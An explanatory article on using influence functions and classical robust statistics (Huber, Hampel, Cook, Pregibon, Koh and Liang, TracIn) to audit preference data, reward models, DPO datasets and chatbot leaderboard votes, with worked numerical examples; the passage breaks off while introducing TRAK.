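# Influence functions and robust statistics for auditing training data and preference datasets

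## Preference data, rankings, and what removing data can reveal

An influence function estimates how much a fitted result would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. It belongs to robust statistics, the branch of statistics concerned with methods that still work when some observations are bad. Both are older than modern machine learning. Researchers now use them to audit the examples that train neural networks, the comparisons from which language models learn which answers people prefer, and the votes behind public chatbot rankings. They look for the data points on which a result depends most, then ask whether those points deserve that much weight.

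Much of the recent work concerns preference data, meaning records in which a person or a model says which of two responses is better.

### What a preference record contains

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) represents a preference record as a prompt, two responses to it, and a label of 0 or 1 that shows which response the labeller preferred. The labeller can be a person or a model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of over 100,000 such pairs. For writing tasks, the developers sampled responses from their own model, scored them with another model, and paired them by score. For instruction-following tasks, they built and annotated the pairs by hand.

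A leaderboard vote is a preference record in which it also matters which models wrote the responses. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a free website that has collected votes since April 2023 and had gathered over 3 million of them when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the first, the second, a tie, or both being bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the site's public log of August 2024, which holds 1,799,991 of these comparisons. Each entry gives the two models, the verdict, the time, the language of the prompt, the lengths of the texts, and a scrambled voter identifier derived from a network address. The log omits the prompts and answers, so an auditor with only the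 log can work out which votes matter most but cannot read what the voters were comparing.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Chatbot Arena* that a large and changing public will not share a grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. This is a reason to collect comparisons even though marks out of ten would carry more information. The log offers some support for this reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that, on pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, evidently because people were getting harder to please. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

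### Three things learned from comparisons

A leaderboard turns the votes into one score per model. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and long used for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each competitor i a score θᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each model an even chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a chance of about 73 per cent. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the analyst has to fix one model's score. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Ties need a special rule, and Chatbot Arena has counted each tie as a win and a loss for both models, at half the weight of a decisive vote.

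The second use is a reward model, a network trained on preference data to score responses. Its output r(x, y) is a single number for response y to prompt x. Training minimises, over all the records, the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

in which "chosen" is the response that the labeller preferred and "rejected" is the other one. This is Bradley–Terry again, with responses as the competitors. When the network scores both responses equally the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and rises to 2.13 when it is behind by 2. Developers then use the scores to steer the training of a language model by reinforcement learning: the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

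Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective just described, reward minus a penalty for drift. For any given reward, that objective has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e raised to the power r/β, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Reading that relation backwards expresses the reward through the two language models, as β times the log of the ratio of their probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, which is fortunate, since it would be very expensive to compute. What remains is the DPO loss:

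−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the frozen starting model. The constant β sets how strongly the method penalizes drift from π₀. The Index SLM developers used 0.1. At that setting, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss on the pair from 0.69 to 0.63.

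All three procedures therefore minimise the same expression, −log σ(d), where d is how far the current fit puts the recorded winner ahead. This matters for auditing because each record's pull on the fit is proportional to 1 − σ(d), the probability the fit gives to the opposite result. If a leaderboard gives model i a 90 per cent chance of beating model j, a vote for i pulls with a strength of 0.1 and a vote for j with a strength of 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO likewise gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Surprising records pull hardest on the fit, whether they come from a mistaken click or an honest minority preference.

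### Eleven votes out of a thousand

Suppose models A and B are compared in 1,000 votes and A wins 505 of them, so A ranks first. Removing eleven of A's wins leaves A with 494 votes and B with 495. B then ranks first, although 98.9 per cent of the data remains.

Removing eleven votes at random would almost never reverse the ranking, because all eleven would have to be wins for A, and the chance of that is about one in 1,900. Random removal imitates sampling variation, which standard errors and confidence intervals describe. Removing the most damaging votes instead tests the worst case, whether the conclusion would fail without some small set of votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports the same gap between chosen and random changes on real leaderboards.

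A 505 to 495 split is a statistical tie, so reversing it by removing votes reveals nothing new. But if A wins 505,000 of 1,000,000 votes, its lead over an even split is ten standard errors, too large to attribute to chance under any ordinary test. Removing 10,001 of A's wins, about 1 per cent of the data, still reverses the ranking. As votes accumulate at the same win rate, the standard error of that rate shrinks, but the fraction of votes that must be removed stays about the same. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found the same sensitivity in analyses other than vote counts. They attribute it to a signal that is weak relative to the noise in the data, and show that it can persist in a large sample even when the statistical model is exactly right.

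Chance would hardly ever produce the worst case, and whether to worry about it anyway depends on how the data came about. Broderick and colleagues give two reasons to worry. Data are seldom missing at random, since some people refuse to answer and some answers get lost. The population we want to apply a result to also always differs somewhat from the one sampled. For a leaderboard, a slightly different public could easily have cast eleven votes differently. A conclusion is *removal-robust* at a given fraction if no removal of up to that fraction of the data can change it. A's first place is removal-robust at 0.9 per cent but not at 1.1 per cent.

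### Corrupted, dominant and manipulated examples

The ranking is fragile because A's lead is small. Removing any eleven of A's 505 wins would have had the same effect, so the tally gives no reason to suspect the eleven that an analyst happens to pick more than the rest.

A *corrupted example* is a data point whose content or label is wrong, whatever the cause. Min and colleagues used influence scores to flag 100 pairs in a widely used preference dataset released by Anthropic, and human annotators judged 47 of them mislabelled. A *dominant example* is one on which a conclusion depends heavily, whether or not the example is correct. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 2 of the 57,477 votes in one Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model ranked first. A *manipulated example* is one that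 somebody added or altered on purpose to shift the result. The same paper cites an attack in which a few hundred injected votes among 1.7 million were enough to change the top of the ranking.

The categories overlap but are not identical. A mislabelled pair may have no visible effect, for instance because a thousand correct pairs push the model the other way. A rigged vote may go to the better response if the attacker votes for a favourite without reading the responses. Of the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues flagged with a method meant to find mistakes, 53 were not judged mislabelled.

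Corruption is also hard to establish. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over five open DPO datasets. In four of them, it agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80 per cent of the pairs. Some of the disagreements must be labelling errors, but in other cases the two responses may be so alike that the choice was arbitrary, and in others the reward model may be wrong.

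A removal test measures how much a result depends on particular data points by identifying the smallest set it can find whose removal changes the result. Determining whether those points are errors, honest but unusual opinions, or the work of an attacker requires evidence from outside the fit, such as the text of the responses, a second opinion from a qualified labeller, or the rest of the voter's history.

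### What it costs to try every removal

The direct way to measure how much a result depends on one data point is to remove the point, refit from scratch, and compare the results. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and doing it for every point in a dataset of N points requires N extra fits. That is manageable for a leaderboard, because a Bradley–Terry model is fast to fit, but for a neural network each fit is a full training run. Koh and Liang (2017) called the procedure "prohibitively slow" in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Despite faster hardware, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) still treats thousands of such runs as infeasible.

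Two networks trained on identical data come out different because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured this effect by repeatedly retraining networks on random subsets of their data. For a small image classifier, the variance due to training randomness was typically 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. For two language models, it was 0.19 and 0.39 times. Those subsets differed by many examples, and a single example usually has a far smaller effect. In an experiment with a small network in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), removing different single examples produced such similar outputs that predicted and measured effects hardly correlated until the results were averaged over a very large number of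 runs.

*LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing individual text sequences from a training set of 1,024, using GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by present standards. Testing 50 of those sequences, one at a time with 50 random seeds each, took 2,550 training runs. Doing the same for all 1,024 would take 51,250.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that removing a whole group at once gives a steadier measurement. The question about conclusions also requires removing groups. In the tally, leave-one-out never changes the order, because A still leads by 504 to 495 or 505 to 494 after any single vote is removed. Only removing a set of votes reverses the order, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly. In an example from Broderick and colleagues, there are about 1.05 billion ways to choose 4 of 400 data points to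 remove, and checking them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years. Even checking every pair is impractical in a larger dataset, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs. There are about 2.4 × 10²⁵ ways to remove eleven votes from 1,000, and a computer that refitted the ranking a billion times a second would need some 750 million years to check them all.

With only two models, it is obvious which votes to drop, because all of A's wins are interchangeable. With dozens of models, the gap between A's and B's scores also depends on how each fared against the others and how the others fared among themselves, so a vote involving neither A nor B can still change it. The analyst therefore gives each vote an *influence score*, a first-order estimate of how much a chosen number (here the gap) changes when the weight of that vote changes. The analyst then sorts the votes by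 influence score, removes those at the top of the list and refits the ranking once. A reversal proves that the ranking depends on those votes, however rough the influence scores were, but if the ranking does not reverse, removing some other set of the same size might still reverse it.

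## Influence and outliers in classical statistics, 1964 to 1990

Influence scores grew out of work that statisticians did between the 1960s and the 1980s. Some wanted estimates that a few bad observations could not badly distort. Others kept the usual estimates and built diagnostics, which measure how much the result depends on each observation. On a leaderboard, the first approach would change the rule that turns votes into scores, while the second would keep the rule and list the votes that affect the scores most.

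### Estimates that bad data cannot wreck

Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, published in 1964 and reprinted in 1992, addresses the problem of estimating the centre of a set of measurements. Huber assumed that most of the measurements come from a normal distribution and a small fraction from another, largely unknown distribution. He then looked for the estimate that performs best in large samples under the worst-case contamination. This estimate lies between the mean and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first encompassing mathematical definition of a model that is only approximately valid.

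Huber's estimates belong to a family now known as M-estimators. An M-estimator chooses the value θ that minimises a sum of penalties, Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ), where ρ grows with the distance between θ and each observation. Squared distance gives the mean and absolute distance gives the median. Huber's penalty is

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise.

The slope of the penalty is how strongly an observation pulls on the estimate. With squared distance, the pull grows without limit as the observation gets farther from the estimate, while with Huber's penalty it levels off at k. The "M" in M-estimator refers to maximum likelihood, the special case where the penalty is the negative log probability of the data. The Bradley–Terry, reward-model and DPO losses all have that form, so much of what follows applies to them.

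Take five readings, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and let the decimal point slip in one, then two, then three of them.

| Readings | Mean | Median | Huber's estimate, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12, 130 | 34.4 | 11 | 11.25 |
| 9, 10, 11, 120, 130 | 56 | 11 | 12 |
| 9, 10, 110, 120, 130 | 75.8 | 110 | 110 |

A single erroneous reading of 130 triples the mean, does not change the median, and moves Huber's estimate by 0.25, to 11.25. Huber's estimate would still be 11.25 if that reading were 13 million.

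### The influence function and the breakdown point

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, gave a general way to describe such differences. Write F for the distribution of the data and T(F) for the estimate computed from it. Now mix in a small share ε of extra data, all of it at the single value x, and measure how fast the estimate moves:

IF(x; T, F) = lim (ε → 0) [ T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F) ] / ε,

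where δₓ is the distribution that puts everything at x. This is the influence function. It is a derivative, taken with respect to the data instead of a parameter.

If the original mean is μ, the mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ and dividing by ε leaves x − μ, so the influence of an observation on the mean is its distance from the mean, which has no upper limit. For the median, the influence is +1/(2f) for any x above the median and −1/(2f) for any x below it, where f is the height of the density at the median. For a standard normal distribution, f is 0.399, so the influence is +1.25 or −1.25. An observation at 100 has an influence of 100 on the mean and 1.25 on the median.

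The median resists outliers but is less precise than the mean on normal data. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is proportional to the average of its squared influence. On normal data that average is 1 for the mean and 1.57 for the median, so an analyst who uses the median needs about 57 per cent more data for the same precision. Huber's compromise was attractive because, with k at about 1.35 standard deviations, its variance on clean normal data is only about 5 per cent above the mean's.

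The influence function describes only the effect of a vanishingly small contamination. The breakdown point measures how much contamination an estimate can tolerate, and is defined as the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value among n can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which statisticians treat as zero because it vanishes as the sample grows. In the table, the median holds until three of the five readings are bad, and in large samples its breakdown point is one half. No sensible estimate of a centre can do better, because once bad readings outnumber good ones, there is no way to tell from the data which group is which.

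An estimator with a high breakdown point can still support a conclusion that reverses when a few data points are removed. The breakdown point concerns whether an estimate can be driven to infinity, but a much smaller change can be enough to reverse a conclusion. In the tally of 505 votes to 495, removing eleven of A's votes reverses the ranking, though A's share of the wins falls only from 50.5 to just under 50 per cent. Broderick and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity to removal as separate from robustness to gross errors.

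In lecture notes on robust statistics, Loh objects to replacing robust estimates with data cleaning followed by an ordinary mean, because outliers can be hard to recognise without a robust estimate to start from. The five readings show how this happens. Suppose we discard any reading more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. With one bad reading, 130 lies 1.8 standard deviations out, so we discard it. With two, the bad readings inflate both the mean and the standard deviation, so 130 lies only 1.2 standard deviations out and we discard nothing. Statisticians call this masking, because the bad readings hide each other. The median is still 11, and the bad readings lie 109 and 119 units from it, while the good ones lie at most 2 units away.

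### Leverage, residuals and Cook's distance

Regression makes the problem harder, because a data point can be unusual in its inputs as well as in its response. Linear regression predicts the response yₙ of point n as xₙᵀθ, where xₙ is the list of the point's inputs and θ is the list of coefficients. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals, the residual rₙ being the recorded response minus the predicted one. The leverage of the point is

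hₙ = xₙᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xₙ,

where X is the table of all the inputs, one row per point. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and does not involve the response at all. It equals the amount by which the prediction at point n moves when somebody changes the recorded response there by one unit.

Influence is roughly leverage times residual, and a line through the origin shows why. Its slope is Σxy / Σx², and if we give point n slightly more weight, the slope changes at the rate

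xₙrₙ / Σx².

A point influences the slope of a fitted line only if it lies away from the mean of x and has a nonzero residual. Suppose there are five points, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so that Σx² = 10. A residual of 1 at x = 2 gives an influence of 0.2 on the slope. A residual of 10 at x = 0 gives none, because x = 0 is the mean. A point at x = 2 that lies exactly on the line also has none, because the line would be the same without it.

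For a regression with several coefficients, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, write the influence of point n on coefficient j as the residual rₙ times the j-th entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹xₙ, which they call a "leverage-like" term. Leverage measures how unusual the inputs are in any direction, whereas this term counts only the direction that bears on coefficient j. For the prediction at the point itself, the influence is exactly the leverage times the residual, hₙrₙ.

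The product also shows why clipping the residuals, as Huber's penalty does, only partly protects a regression. Clipping limits the residual's part of the product but not the inputs' part. A point with extreme inputs can pull the line so close to itself that its residual is too small to be clipped.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined leverage and residual into one number per data point. Analysts at the time would look at the residuals and at the variances that reflect leverage, and then had to weigh the two by eye. Cook measured instead how far the whole set of coefficients moves when the analyst deletes the point:

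Dₙ = (θ̂ − θ̂₍₋ₙ₎)ᵀ XᵀX (θ̂ − θ̂₍₋ₙ₎) / (p s²) = (tₙ² / p) · hₙ / (1 − hₙ).

Here θ̂ is the fit on all the data, θ̂₍₋ₙ₎ the fit without point n, p the number of coefficients, and s² the estimated variance of the errors. The studentized residual tₙ is the residual divided by its own standard error, s√(1 − hₙ). The second expression can be computed from the original regression alone, without the separate regression for each point that the first appears to need.

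Cook used four points to show why neither the residual nor the leverage is enough alone. Their studentized residuals are 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196, and their leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The squared residuals are 1, 3, 9 and 27, and the leverage factors h/(1 − h) are 9, 3, 1 and one third. The product is 9 for every point, so all four matter equally. With three coefficients and 27 data points, D is 3 for each, and deleting any one of them would move the estimate to the edge of its 95 per cent confidence region. An analyst could suspect errors in the responses of the two points with large residuals, but would check the inputs of the other two, whose responses are unremarkable.

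Cook's main example is a well-known dataset on American employment from 1947 to 1962, with six economic variables as inputs. The year 1956 has the largest studentized residual and 1962 has the highest leverage, but 1951 has the largest D. Deleting 1951 would move the coefficients to the edge of a 35 per cent confidence region, whereas Cook wanted the deletion of any one point to keep them well within a region of about 10 per cent. He remarks that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. So 1951 seems to be a dominant example rather than a corrupted one, because the year was unlike the others and its figures may be correct.

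Cook's distance, D, measures a point's influence on all the coefficients together, but an auditor usually cares about one number, such as the gap between two models. Cook also gave a version for a single combination of coefficients and showed that, for a given point, it cannot exceed p times D, where p is the number of coefficients. A point with a tiny D therefore cannot have moved any prediction much relative to that prediction's standard error, but the auditor's number may have barely changed even when D is large.

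By the mid-1980s, statisticians had begun to combine the two aims. Huang and colleagues recount that in 1986 Atkinson proposed using least median of squares regression to identify suspect points, then checking each one with ordinary influence measures. This regression minimises the median squared residual instead of the sum, so it tolerates almost half the data being bad.

### Pregibon's extension to votes and other yes-or-no outcomes

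Unlike a continuous measurement, a vote has only two possible outcomes. The standard tool for such data is logistic regression, which sets the probability of a "yes" to pₙ = σ(xₙᵀθ), with the same σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. No closed formula gives the fit, so Cook's shortcut doesn't carry over directly. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, warned that such fits are extremely sensitive to both outlying responses and extreme inputs. He built diagnostics from quantities that the fitting procedure already produces, so they require almost no extra computation.

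In logistic regression, the residual becomes yₙ − pₙ, the outcome (1 or 0) minus its fitted probability. Each point also gets a weight vₙ = pₙ(1 − pₙ), which is ¼ when pₙ is ½ and close to zero when pₙ is near 0 or 1. The leverage becomes vₙ · xₙᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xₙ, where V is the diagonal matrix of these weights. Leverage therefore depends on the fit as well as the inputs, and a point with extreme inputs can have low leverage if its fitted probability is near 0 or 1.

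Pregibon's own example has 39 tests of whether the rate and volume of a person's breathing constricted their blood vessels. *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, a worked example from the statistics library statsmodels, recomputes it. Tests 4 and 18 have the largest Cook's distances, 0.43 and 0.33, and the next largest is 0.07. Their leverages, 0.087 and 0.095, are close to the average of 0.077, but their standardized residuals are large, at 3.7 and 3.1. Test 31 has a higher leverage, 0.25, but a Cook's distance of only 0.06 because the model predicts its outcome fairly well.

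In their paper on leaderboard votes, Huang and colleagues use the fact that the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression. The input for a vote between models i and j is a vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so xₙᵀθ is the score gap θᵢ − θⱼ. Pregibon's diagnostics therefore apply directly to votes.

### Deriving the influence formula

Cook (1986) thought that Hampel's influence function had helped in designing robust estimators but might be more of a hindrance in diagnostics, because it relies on a function of the true distribution behind the data. The same formula can be derived from the observed data alone for least squares, logistic regression and any other fit that minimises a smooth loss.

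Give each data point a weight wₙ, equal to 1 if the point is in the data and 0 if it is out. Intermediate weights make no practical sense for a vote, but they allow us to take derivatives. The fit θ̂(w) minimises the weighted loss Σ wₘℓₘ(θ), where ℓₘ is the loss on point m. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

Σ wₘgₘ(θ̂(w)) = 0, where gₘ is the gradient of ℓₘ.

This is true whatever the weights are. If we change wₙ a little and refit, the left side is zero before and after, so its derivative with respect to wₙ is zero too. The weight wₙ enters the sum in two places. It multiplies gₙ directly, and it also shifts θ̂, which changes every gradient in the sum. Differentiating both gives

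gₙ + H · dθ̂/dwₙ = 0,

where H = Σ wₘ∇²ℓₘ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Solving for the derivative gives the influence formula:

dθ̂/dwₙ = −H⁻¹gₙ.

Removing a point changes its weight from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the fit moves by about +H⁻¹gₙ. For a quantity of interest φ(θ) that depends on the data only through the fit, the chain rule gives an influence score of −∇φᵀH⁻¹gₙ.

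For least squares with half the squared residual as the loss, gₙ is −xₙrₙ and H is XᵀX, so the formula gives the leverage-like term times the residual. For logistic regression, gₙ is −xₙ(yₙ − pₙ) and H is XᵀVX. Some authors define H as an average over the data instead of a sum, which requires a factor of 1/N elsewhere.

Broderick and colleagues derive the formula with the implicit function theorem, which requires smooth gradients and an invertible H. In a Bradley–Terry model, H is not invertible until the analyst fixes one model's score. They also show that N times the influence score is Hampel's influence function, with the sample's empirical distribution in place of F. Because the gradients sum to zero at the fit, the influence scores do too.

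### The tally of 505 to 495

The tally of 1,000 votes between A and B makes a good test because the right answer is known. Fix B's score at 0 and let d be the gap. The fitted probability that A wins is 0.505, so d = ln(505/495) = 0.0200. Each vote, whichever way it went, contributes 0.505 × 0.495 to the curvature, and H = 1,000 × 0.505 × 0.495 = 249.975. The gradient of a vote for A is −(1 − 0.505) = −0.495, and removing that vote changes the gap by about

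−0.495 / 249.975 = −0.00198.

Dividing 0.0200 by 0.00198 gives 10.1, so the formula predicts that A stays barely ahead after ten removals and falls behind B after eleven. In fact, ten removals produce an exact tie and eleven put B ahead. The formula is off by a tenth of a vote because it approximates a logarithmic gap with a straight line. The influences sum to zero, as they should, because the 505 votes for A have an influence of +0.00198 each, totaling +1, and the 495 votes for B have −0.00202 each, totaling −1.

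When there is a third model, C, votes involving C indirectly affect the gap between A and B. Inverting H accounts for these effects, so no one has to trace them by hand. Suppose each of the three pairs has met 100 times with an even split. An A-over-B vote then has an influence of 0.0133 on the gap between A and B, and an A-over-C vote has half that influence. A B-over-C vote has the same influence as an A-over-C vote but with the opposite sign, because evidence for B against C is indirectly evidence for B against A.

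### When the removed point has high leverage

The formula uses the curvature H of the full dataset, but removing a point also removes its contribution to H. The change hardly matters for one vote in a thousand, but it matters a great deal for a high-leverage point, which by definition supplies much of the curvature in its direction.

The remedy is to take one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a bowl with the same slope and curvature and jumps to the bottom of the bowl. Start from the full fit θ̂ and consider the remaining data alone. All the gradients together add up to zero, so those of the remaining points add up to −gₙ. Their curvature is H − Hₙ, where Hₙ is what the removed point contributed. The step to the bottom of the bowl therefore gives

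θ̂₍₋ₙ₎ ≈ θ̂ + (H − Hₙ)⁻¹gₙ = θ̂ + H⁻¹gₙ / (1 − hₙ).

The second form, which holds for linear and logistic regression, divides the influence formula by one minus the leverage. Each vote in the tally has a leverage of 0.001, so the correction is a tenth of one per cent. At a leverage of 0.5, the correction doubles the predicted change, and at 0.9, the leverage of the first of Cook's four points, it multiplies the predicted change by ten. Huang and colleagues say the corrected score takes only slightly more computation.

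For least squares the loss is quadratic, so the corrected formula is exact. The mean of the readings 9, 10, 11, 12 and 130 is an example, since it is a regression in which every point has a leverage of 1/n, here 0.2. The uncorrected formula predicts that removing 130 will lower the mean by (130 − 34.4)/5 = 19.12. Dividing by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 gives 23.9, which is the actual fall, from 34.4 to 10.5. In logistic regression the corrected formula is only approximate. According to the statsmodels example, it is usually accurate for small changes and understates large ones, although the influential points still show up clearly.

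Votes on a leaderboard have high leverage when a model has few of them. If a new model has only ten votes, all against the same opponent, each vote has a leverage of 0.1, a hundred times that of a vote in the tally. The uncorrected formula then understates the effect of removing one of the ten votes by about a tenth.

The same step works for a group, with the group's gradients and curvature in place of the single point's. For the eleven votes, it predicts that the gap will fall by 0.02202, which matches the true fall to four digits. Adding up the eleven influence scores gives 0.02178. Correcting each score for its own vote's leverage raises the total only to 0.02180, because each correction accounts for losing one vote but not the other ten. The shortfall is about 1 per cent among a thousand interchangeable votes, but it is much larger when the removed points supplied most of the evidence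 about some coefficient.

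## Influence functions in neural networks, 2017 to 2026

The influence formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, H, which is far too large to store for most neural networks. H has about 10,000 entries for a Bradley–Terry leaderboard of 100 models, but 10¹⁸ for a network with a billion parameters, which would take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. The derivation of the formula also assumes that training ends at a minimum of the loss, which seldom happens with neural networks. Researchers have found several ways to work around the size of H, but they still disagree about what the scores mean when the network is not at a minimum.

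### One calculation per test example

Koh and Liang took the loss on a single test example as the quantity of interest. The influence score of training point n is then

−∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ gₙ,

where ∇ℓ(test) is the gradient of the test loss and gₙ is the gradient of the loss on the training point. A positive score means that more weight on the training point would raise the test loss, so removing the point should lower it.

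The order of multiplication greatly affects the amount of computation. Computing H⁻¹gₙ first would require a separate calculation with H for every training point. Koh and Liang instead computed s = H⁻¹∇ℓ(test) once, then took the inner product of s with each gₙ. Each test example therefore needs one lengthy calculation with H and one gradient per training point.

That expensive calculation doesn't require H itself, only products of H with a vector. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. For a single training point, a computer can find it in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. One way to get from such products to H⁻¹v is to start with u = v and repeat the update

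u ← v + (I − H)u,

where I is the identity matrix. If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, u would go through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 on its way to 2, which is 1/0.5. The analyst first has to scale the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1. Koh and Liang estimated H at each update from one randomly drawn training point. On 55,000 images of handwritten digits, averaging ten runs of 5,000 updates gave influence scores for a logistic regression that closely matched leave-one-out retraining.

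In a network that has not reached a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and inverting H then gives estimates with the wrong sign in those directions. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang tried this on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. They picked a digit that the network misclassified and took the 100 training images with the most influence on it. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. To measure the actual changes, they removed each image in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. Their choice not to retrain from random weights became important in the later dispute.

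### Searching for flipped labels

An auditor looking for mislabelled data may have no trusted test set. Koh and Liang therefore measured each training point's influence on its own loss. This self-influence has size gₙᵀH⁻¹gₙ and estimates how much worse the model would fit the point if trained without it. In least squares it equals the leverage times the squared residual, so it is close to Cook's distance without the correction for high leverage. A mislabelled point tends to score highly because the rest of the data leads the model to predict a different label.

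They tested the idea on Enron1, a collection of spam and ordinary emails, using 4,147 for training and 1,035 for testing. They flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of the training emails and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They simulated a reviewer who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than a random order or an order by training loss. The comparison with training loss matters because anyone who has trained a model already has the losses. But the formula was already known to work for logistic regression, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep networks.

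The same paper gives an example of correct data with too much influence on a model. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, the four training records were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

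Koh and Liang also used influence to construct manipulated examples. They took an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish, trained only its final layer, and altered training images by amounts too small to see. They reversed the prediction on 335 of 591 test images by altering only one of the 1,800 training images at a time, with a different altered image for each test image.

### TracIn: adding up gradient products

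Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, did without the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the test loss during training and credits each example with the reductions that occur when the network trains on it. If training used one example at a time, the credits would add up exactly to the total fall in test loss. For small steps, the credit from one step is roughly the step size times the inner product of two gradients. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version uses k saved copies of the network, known as checkpoints:

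TracInCP(z, test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, test), for i = 1 to k.

Here θᵢ is the list of parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the step size. The score is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces the loss on the test example. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign convention.

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For 10 per cent of them, they replaced the correct label with the wrong one that a trained network rated most likely. A 56-layer network trained on the altered data had a test accuracy of 87.0 per cent, down from 93.4 with the original labels. The fifth of the photographs with the highest TracIn self-influence contained over 80 per cent of the wrong labels, while the top fifth ranked by influence functions contained fewer than half. Both methods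 used only the network's last layer because the full Hessian required too much computation, so the result does not show how well influence functions would work with all the layers.

The choice of checkpoints is a source of error. In the same experiment, an early checkpoint flagged more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one flagged more trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) objects that the theory behind TracIn assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, which would be far too slow in practice.

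Koh and Liang had already shown that leaving out H⁻¹ can give influence estimates the wrong sign. In a logistic regression that separated the digits 1 and 7, leaving it out made every training image with the test image's label look helpful and every other image look harmful, although many of the harmful images actually had the same label as the test image. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images is never negative, and only the labels determine the sign of the estimate.

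### TRAK: turning the network back into logistic regression

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates a neural network classifier with logistic regression, a model for which Pregibon's leave-one-out formula works well. Close to its trained parameters, a network's output is approximately a linear function of those parameters. A yes-or-no classifier therefore behaves approximately like a logistic regression whose inputs for each example are the entries of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters.

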